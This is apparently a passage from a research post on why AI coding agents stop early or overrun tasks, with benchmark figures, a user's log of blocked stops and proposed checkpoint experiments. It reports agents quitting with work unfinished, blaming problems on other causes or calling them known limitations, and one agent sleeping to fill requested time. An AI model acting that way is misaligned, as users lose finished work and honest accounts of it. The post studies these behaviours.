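| Steps after first correct version | 16 | 18 | 57 | 56 |
| Share of run after first correct version | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |

Two commercial models showed the same pattern on the Python tasks, with medians of 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. In the models whose activity the researchers broke down, 48% to 63% of the later steps were checks such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% were spent looking through the code. In 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and never fixed it.

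We can tell that an agent stopped late only in hindsight, because the agent can't see the hidden tests. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed, so some further checking is sensible.

It is less clear how much further work is sensible. After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, and in 80% to 87% of those runs it then submitted the code it already had. When the researchers asked it at that point whether to submit, it answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although its code was already correct in 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue. The harness's prompt included an instruction to test unusual cases before finishing. Replacing this with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced costs by only 8.4%.

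This caution fits a reward for passing hidden tests that doesn't charge for extra steps. It also fits imitation of careful example sessions.

The contrast with AutoLab comes partly from how the runs were measured. Cim and colleagues calculated the extra steps only for runs that ended with a correct repair, so their method can detect late stops but not agents that quit without a correct repair. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Python tasks, so more than half of its runs were left out. On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, extra time can raise the recorded score but never lower it, so continuing looks harmless at worst.

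### Do agents have a habitual length?

Agents may drift toward a habitual length learned from the sessions they trained on, which would explain both patterns, since they would run over on short tasks and stop early on long ones. Suppose a model's habitual length is one hour and each run lasts the geometric mean of that hour and the time the task needs. The model would then spend 30 minutes on a 15-minute task and stop working on a four-hour task after two hours.

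The run lengths differ too much for all agents to share a single stopping habit. The AutoLab runs averaged about 2 hours and the FrontierSWE runs about 12.8. The average on the first version of FrontierSWE was 11 hours, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. The two-hour limit on most AutoLab runs can't explain the gap, because an agent that stops at 32% of two hours has run for only 38 minutes. But the models and harnesses differed, so each model could still have its own habit.

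The repair tasks allow a rough test of whether a given model tends toward a fixed total run length. Laguna-XS.2 needed 12 more steps to reach a correct version on the tasks in nine languages than on the Python tasks. Its runs were also 13 steps longer, and the number of steps after the repair hardly changed, from 57 to 56. If total length were fixed, it would have had about 12 fewer steps left for checking. Qwen3-Coder followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. These are medians over different tasks, so there could still be a weak pull toward a habitual length, but the results look more like a fixed amount of checking.

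*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The study gave agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work, with three different durations for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 appeared to behave as the habit would predict. It overran 79% of the shortest requests, with a median run 1.8 times the requested length, and quit early on 89% of the longest, with a median run 0.3 times the requested length.

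Comparing runs of the same task gives a simpler explanation. When the requested time grew 16-fold, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, because it mostly took as long as the task needed. An agent that needs ten minutes for a task will overrun a five-minute request and fall far short of an 80-minute one, even if it has no habitual run length. GPT-5.6 Sol worked 5.0 times as long and GPT-6 Astra 12.1 times. Swapping the harnesses of Fable and Astra changed the difference between them only slightly, so it came mainly from the models.

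The requested time had a much larger effect on how long Fable worked when the task was open-ended, like AutoLab's tasks. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 when asked for 40, and 61 when asked for 150. It left more than half of the time unused in each run, but the run lengths differed more than they would have if Fable had a fixed habit of stopping after a certain time.

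An agent can use the full time without doing more work. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, but in 14 of 158 runs with usable records it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest. An agent that stops well before a requested time may therefore have nothing useful left to do, especially on a task with a definite answer.

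An agent that routinely checks its work, submits it and ends the run could stop too late on some tasks and too early on others, even if it has no habitual run length. In a small repair, the code is often correct before the checks begin, so the whole routine looks unnecessary. In an open-ended task, the agent can complete the same routine after its first decent result and stop with hours left to improve it. This would also explain why the number of steps after a correct repair stayed nearly constant for each model. The explanation is untested, because the repair and long-run studies used different models and neither measured the routine in both settings.

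## Tests that could separate the explanations

Anyone who wants to trace early stopping to training first has to rule out the product around the model. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three product changes were responsible. Each could be mistaken for an effect of training:

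| Change | In effect | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | A reward that charges for length |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A context limit |
| Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Short tuning examples |

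Anthropic found that the changes did not affect its API, which gives developers direct access to the same models, so the models' weights presumably stayed the same. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic describes a model that seemed less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive, but doesn't mention early stopping.

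### A user's log of blocked stops

One user recorded early stopping in this period. benvanik (2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which became issue 42796 on the product's GitHub page. The user had written a stop hook, a small program that runs when the agent tries to end its turn. If the agent's last message contained one of more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point", the hook blocked the stop and told the agent to continue. benvanik counted 173 blocked stops from 8 to 25 March and none before.

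The totals don't quite agree. The daily counts add up to 176 and the categories to only 149:

| What the agent's message did | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Blamed a problem on something other than its own changes | 73 |
| Asked permission to continue | 40 |
| Proposed a stopping point | 18 |
| Called a problem a known limitation or future work | 14 |
| Mentioned the length of the session | 4 |

The absence of earlier refusals is weak evidence of a sudden change. benvanik added each phrase to the hook after the agent had tried to stop, so the hook could hardly have caught those attempts. The amount of work doesn't explain the difference, because the report's figures imply about 14,400 file edits in the three weeks before 8 March and 14,900 in the 16 days after.

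None of Anthropic's three changes easily explains the log either. The log ends the day before the bug appeared and three weeks before the brevity instruction. The timing fits the lower default effort, but the report's author wrote in a Hacker News thread titled *Issue* that he had set effort to the maximum. He had also turned off adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason.

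Even the effort setting doesn't show how much a model reasons on a given turn. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, examined five sessions from another user, all run at high effort, and found that the model had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. A study of stopping should therefore fix the model version, prompt, harness and effort, and record the amount of reasoning on every turn.

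### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results for several tests when the product stays the same. Each prediction below assumes a single cause. "Context limit" here means that examples or attempts had to fit into a limited window during training.

| Test | Document lengths | Short tuning examples | Context limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Stops early | Rarely stops early | Rarely stops early | Rarely stops early |
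| Instruction-tuned checkpoint | Little change | More early stops | More only if examples had to fit the window | Little change |
| Reward-trained checkpoint | Little change | Little change | More near the limit | More early stops |
| Larger displayed budget | No change | No change | Later stops | Later only if the model learned to watch its budget |
| Context reset | Later if text length is the cue | Later if text length is the cue | Later stops | Little change if shallow grading is the cause |
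| Longer tuning examples | Little change | Far fewer early stops | Fewer only if the window also grows | Little change |
| Length penalty removed | No change | No change | No change | Fewer if the penalty was the cause |
| Refused stop | Continues to the next natural ending | Continues, but less well past familiar lengths | Soon tries to stop again near the limit | Continues until the work looks good enough to pass |

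Researchers can change the displayed budget, reset the context or refuse to let the model stop without retraining it. These tests take little compute, but they mostly identify what triggers early stopping, as Cognition's window experiment did. The result of a context reset also depends on the quality of the summary.

Refusing an agent's attempt to stop is most useful for finding out whether it could have done more. A harness could refuse half of all stops at random and accept the rest, then grade the work at the first attempted stop and again at the end. If the refused runs complete many of the missing requirements, the agent could have continued. Claude Code already supports hooks that can refuse a stop, and Anthropic's documentation lists "Stop" among the events that can run a hook.

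When the agent mentioned the length of the session, benvanik's hook returned a message that sessions were unlimited. That message blocked the stop but could also correct a belief about the budget, so we couldn't tell which made the agent continue. A neutral request to continue would avoid this problem.

### The same unfinished transcript at every stage

The strongest test for finding the source gives every checkpoint of one model the same unfinished work:

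1. Choose a model family whose developers published checkpoints from every stage.
2. Collect transcripts of unfinished tasks and cut each one at several points.
3. Make a second version of each transcript in which the work is complete.
4. Give the identical text to every checkpoint and measure how often it ends the run.
5. Look for the stage at which stopping rises on the unfinished versions but not on the complete ones.

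*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run that would suit the second step. A Qwen model assigned a research task wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was "Ready for your next instruction" and ended the run after four turns without writing any code for an experiment. Researchers could cut the transcript just before the closing message and see which checkpoints write a similar message.

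Cim and colleagues found that coding agents often continue after a correct repair, so training that makes an agent stop sooner could simply be correcting that. The complete versions guard against mistaking this correction for learning to stop early.

Several model families now allow this comparison. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released models from the Allen Institute for AI along with the data and checkpoints from every stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models and 380 checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another release covering pretraining through reinforcement learning.

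Olmo 3 is especially useful because its training branches. The developers trained three kinds of model from the same base: an Instruct model that answers directly, a Think model that reasons at length first, and a 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero model that went straight to reinforcement learning. If the Instruct model stops early and the RL-Zero model doesn't, reinforcement learning in general is an unlikely cause. The Instruct branch also included preference training designed to favor concise answers. Comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage could show whether training for concise answers also makes the model stop before its work is finished.

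One of Greenblatt's guesses is that agents quit because developers train them to avoid infinite loops. Researchers could test this with K2-Horizon's 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models. Long training made these models prone to repetition, so their developers added a brief final stage of preference training that used examples of the models' own loops. If training against loops causes quitting, the checkpoint just after this stage should be more likely to stop with work unfinished than the checkpoint just before it.

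### Measuring the stopping probability

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has already compared end-token probabilities across training stages, though on mathematics problems with a single answer. It found that a base model and its later versions may use different tokens to stop. At the ends of answers, early in the paper's training run, Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave its usual end token a probability of about 80%, but gave the one a later Qwen model usually uses only about 1 in 100 billion. Someone who measured only the second token would wrongly conclude that the base model almost never stops.

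The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that end the answer:

stopping probability = P(first end token) + P(second end token) + …

Yang and colleagues also tracked which end token K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model used at different stages of training. The pretrained checkpoint mainly used the token that ends a document, while the final model used the one that ends a chat message. Most of the shift happened in mid-training, when developers continue next-token training on more selective data before instruction tuning. Researchers who compared only the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints could therefore attribute too much of the shift to instruction tuning.

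Their measurements come from points where the model's answers ended or hit the length limit, so they don't show how often each checkpoint would stop with work remaining. For agents, counting end tokens is also not enough, because messages with tool calls finish with them too. Researchers would have to generate many possible next turns from each point where a transcript is cut off and count the turns without a tool call. In 1,000 turns, a 2% chance of stopping would produce about 20 endings, and a 0.5% chance would produce about 5.

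The method that Bogdanov and colleagues used for their marshmallow test could combine the results from different cuts. Their model estimates the log-odds of stopping at each step:

log(h / (1 − h)) = baseline for that step + effects of the experimental conditions

Here h is the probability of stopping. Including the checkpoint as one of the conditions would give an estimate of how much each training stage changes the odds of stopping at the same point in the same transcript. The separate baselines keep a checkpoint from looking more persistent just because its results come from earlier cuts.

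*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on completed answers to estimate, at every token, how much text is still to come. Its average error when predicting from the prompt alone was about 10% for mathematics and 15% for code. Such an estimator could show which passages suggest that an answer is about to end. Researchers could train one for each checkpoint and test whether a tidy summary sharply lowers the expected remaining length. The estimator would predict how much more the model will write, which may be quite different from how much work is left.

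A published checkpoint isn't always trained directly from the one published before it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows social bias, not early stopping, through all the stages of Olmo 2, an earlier family from the same institute. Two of the three models were made by merging several mid-training runs, so the researchers had to choose one run to represent that stage. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 checkpoints from seven families, found that one instruction-tuned model had started from a different base checkpoint than the published one.

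### Crossing the examples with the reward

Comparing checkpoints shows when the stopping probability changes, but a single training stage can change many things at once. A crossed experiment would start from the same base model and vary the length of the tuning examples and the length penalty independently.

The long and short sets of examples need to cover nearly the same work. Both can be built from projects that each need about 200 turns. The long set keeps each project as a single session with one ending, while the short set splits it into ten tasks of about 20 turns, each with its own request and ending. Every ending in both sets then follows a completed request.

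Researchers would tune one copy of the base model on each set, then train two versions of each copy with different rewards. Both rewards would increase with the share of requirements met, but one would also subtract a small penalty per token. Everything else, including the tasks and the turn limit, would stay the same. The four models would then attempt new projects that need about 100 turns.

Suppose the shares of runs that end early are as follows. These numbers are invented:

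| | No charge for length | Charge for length |
|---|---|---|
| Long examples | 10% | 20% |
| Short examples | 25% | 55% |

Short examples raise the early-stopping rate by 15 percentage points without the charge, and the charge raises it by 10 points with long examples. If the two effects added up, the model with both would stop early in 35% of runs (a 10% baseline plus 15 and 10). It actually stops early in 55%, so the combination adds another 20 points, which statisticians call an interaction.

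An interaction in percentage points can be an artifact of the scale, so the analysis should also compare odds. In the example, short examples triple the odds of an early stop, from 1/9 to 1/3, and the charge multiplies them by 2.25. Together they would raise the odds to 0.75, which means about 43% of answers would stop early. The invented result of 55% is still higher, so the charge has a stronger effect on a model that learned from short examples. A result near 43% would mean that each factor multiplies the odds independently.

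The researchers should also test the two tuned models before reinforcement learning, because the final results alone don't show whether each reward increased or reduced early stopping. Suppose the model tuned on short examples stops early in 40% of runs at that point. The reward without a penalty would then have reduced early stopping to 25%, and the reward with a penalty would have increased it to 55%.

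Researchers have run parts of this design, but measured other outcomes. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that tuning only on short examples often gives worse results after reinforcement learning than tuning on varied lengths, even when it gives better results at first. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes training three models with length controls of different strengths. Average accuracy did not always rise with length, so testing several penalty strengths would be more informative than testing one.

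An outside group could run the full experiment, at least with a small model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the published training of the one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 from mid-training onward with some of the text replaced, and put the altered model and a control through the same instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A model of that size may be too weak for 100-turn projects, so the first version might have to use shorter tasks.

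Each combination also needs several training runs, because results can depend on the random seed. This happened in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) when reinforcement learning started from very early Olmo 2 checkpoints, and the problem was not visible in the training reward. With three seeds each, the four combinations would take 12 runs.

The condition without a length penalty isn't necessarily neutral toward length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that some training algorithms, including GRPO, calculate updates in a way that favors certain lengths. The choice of problems also matters. A Qwen model's answers became much shorter when it trained on one dataset and grew when the researchers added a second. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also reports answers that shrank during reinforcement learning without a length penalty.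 Removing the explicit penalty may therefore leave some pressure to be brief, so reward could still be a cause even if answer lengths don't change.

### Obstacles to a clean answer

Yang and colleagues note that most base models can't use tools or hold a conversation over several turns. Given an agent's transcript, a base model might invent the user's next message, which counts as neither stopping early nor deciding to continue. Worked examples in the prompt would help, but they would also show the model where answers end. Researchers could measure this effect by giving every checkpoint the same examples and varying the length of those examples.

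A low stopping probability in a base model can also result from how the developers handled the end token. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model that often gave a correct answer and then continued with unrelated text. During continued pretraining, its developers had put an end token between documents but had not trained the model to predict it. Comparing this model with later checkpoints would make instruction tuning look like the source of all stopping, even if ordinary pretraining would have taught some of it.

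**Pretraining text now contains model output.** About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining text are synthetic, and its mid-training includes agent sessions. Olmo 3's mid-training includes example instructions and reasoning in the style of later training. If a base model trained on such text stops early, it may have learned to do so from the output of models already trained with reinforcement learning.

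An older model would provide a cleaner baseline. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) used Pythia, a family of models whose pretraining text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Pythia models are too weak for long agent tasks, but researchers could still measure whether they predict that a written report will end after a summary.

**Tuning examples come from reward-trained models.** In the crossed experiment, both sets of examples could carry habits that an earlier model learned from reward. At least one ending habit can pass from model to model. Yang and colleagues trained K2-Horizon's pretrained checkpoint to match the final model's token probabilities on its own answers, and the checkpoint adopted the final model's end token without any reward for correct answers. Later in the same run, it almost stopped ending its answers, so a copied habit may not last.

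Training on human-written sessions would prevent a model from inheriting early stopping from another model's examples, but long sessions are expensive to collect. An easier test is to have one model write examples for the same tasks before and after its reinforcement learning, then train new models on each set. If only the models trained on the second set learn to stop early, the habit probably came from the reward used to train the model that wrote the examples, though changes in that model's skill could also affect them.

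**Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the starting model already does.** It can reward only behavior that occurs during training. If a model quits in 1% of attempts, 64 attempts have about a 47% chance of including at least one quit (1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47). If that attempt scores well, training can make quitting common. If the model quits once in 100 billion attempts, training will almost certainly never have a quit to reward.

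*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives an example of such strengthening. One starting checkpoint called tools often but had not learned to use them well. Reinforcement learning that scored only the final outcome amplified its faulty habits until training collapsed. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can also combine simpler skills into new kinds of reasoning if the model has already learned those skills. An agent might similarly combine writing a summary with predicting how a shallow grader will score it, even if it rarely combined the two before.

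The tendency to stop early may have more than one source. Pretraining or examples could supply an occasional early stop, and reward could make it frequent. The crossed experiment would show this as an interaction between the two factors, and it would then make little sense to attribute a separate share of the effect to each.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Asking a model why it stopped may not reveal the cause. Šekrst proposes two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence: the statement must be about the model that produced it, and the state it describes must have helped cause the statement. A message such as "I am running low on context" could fail the second condition if the model learned the phrase from example sessions and writes it whenever it ends a long job.

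Šekrst studied statements about consciousness in models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used for instruction tuning. The tuned models' answers also changed greatly when Šekrst left out the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The work shows how a model's fluent statement about itself can come from its tuning examples, though it doesn't test explanations for stopping early.

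Claude wrote the report on the blocked stops and attributed them to shallower reasoning. In a closing note, it added that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply, so it had to infer the cause from logs. Cherny replied in the *Issue* thread that a display change had removed reasoning from the stored transcripts, and that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

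Researchers can test an agent's stated reason for stopping by changing the circumstances the agent cites. If an agent says it is stopping because few tokens remain, they can rerun the same transcript with a larger displayed budget. If the agent stops just as often but now calls the remaining work "out of scope", the budget was probably not the cause. Counting stated reasons without testing them can mislead, as it would have in the type-error experiment.
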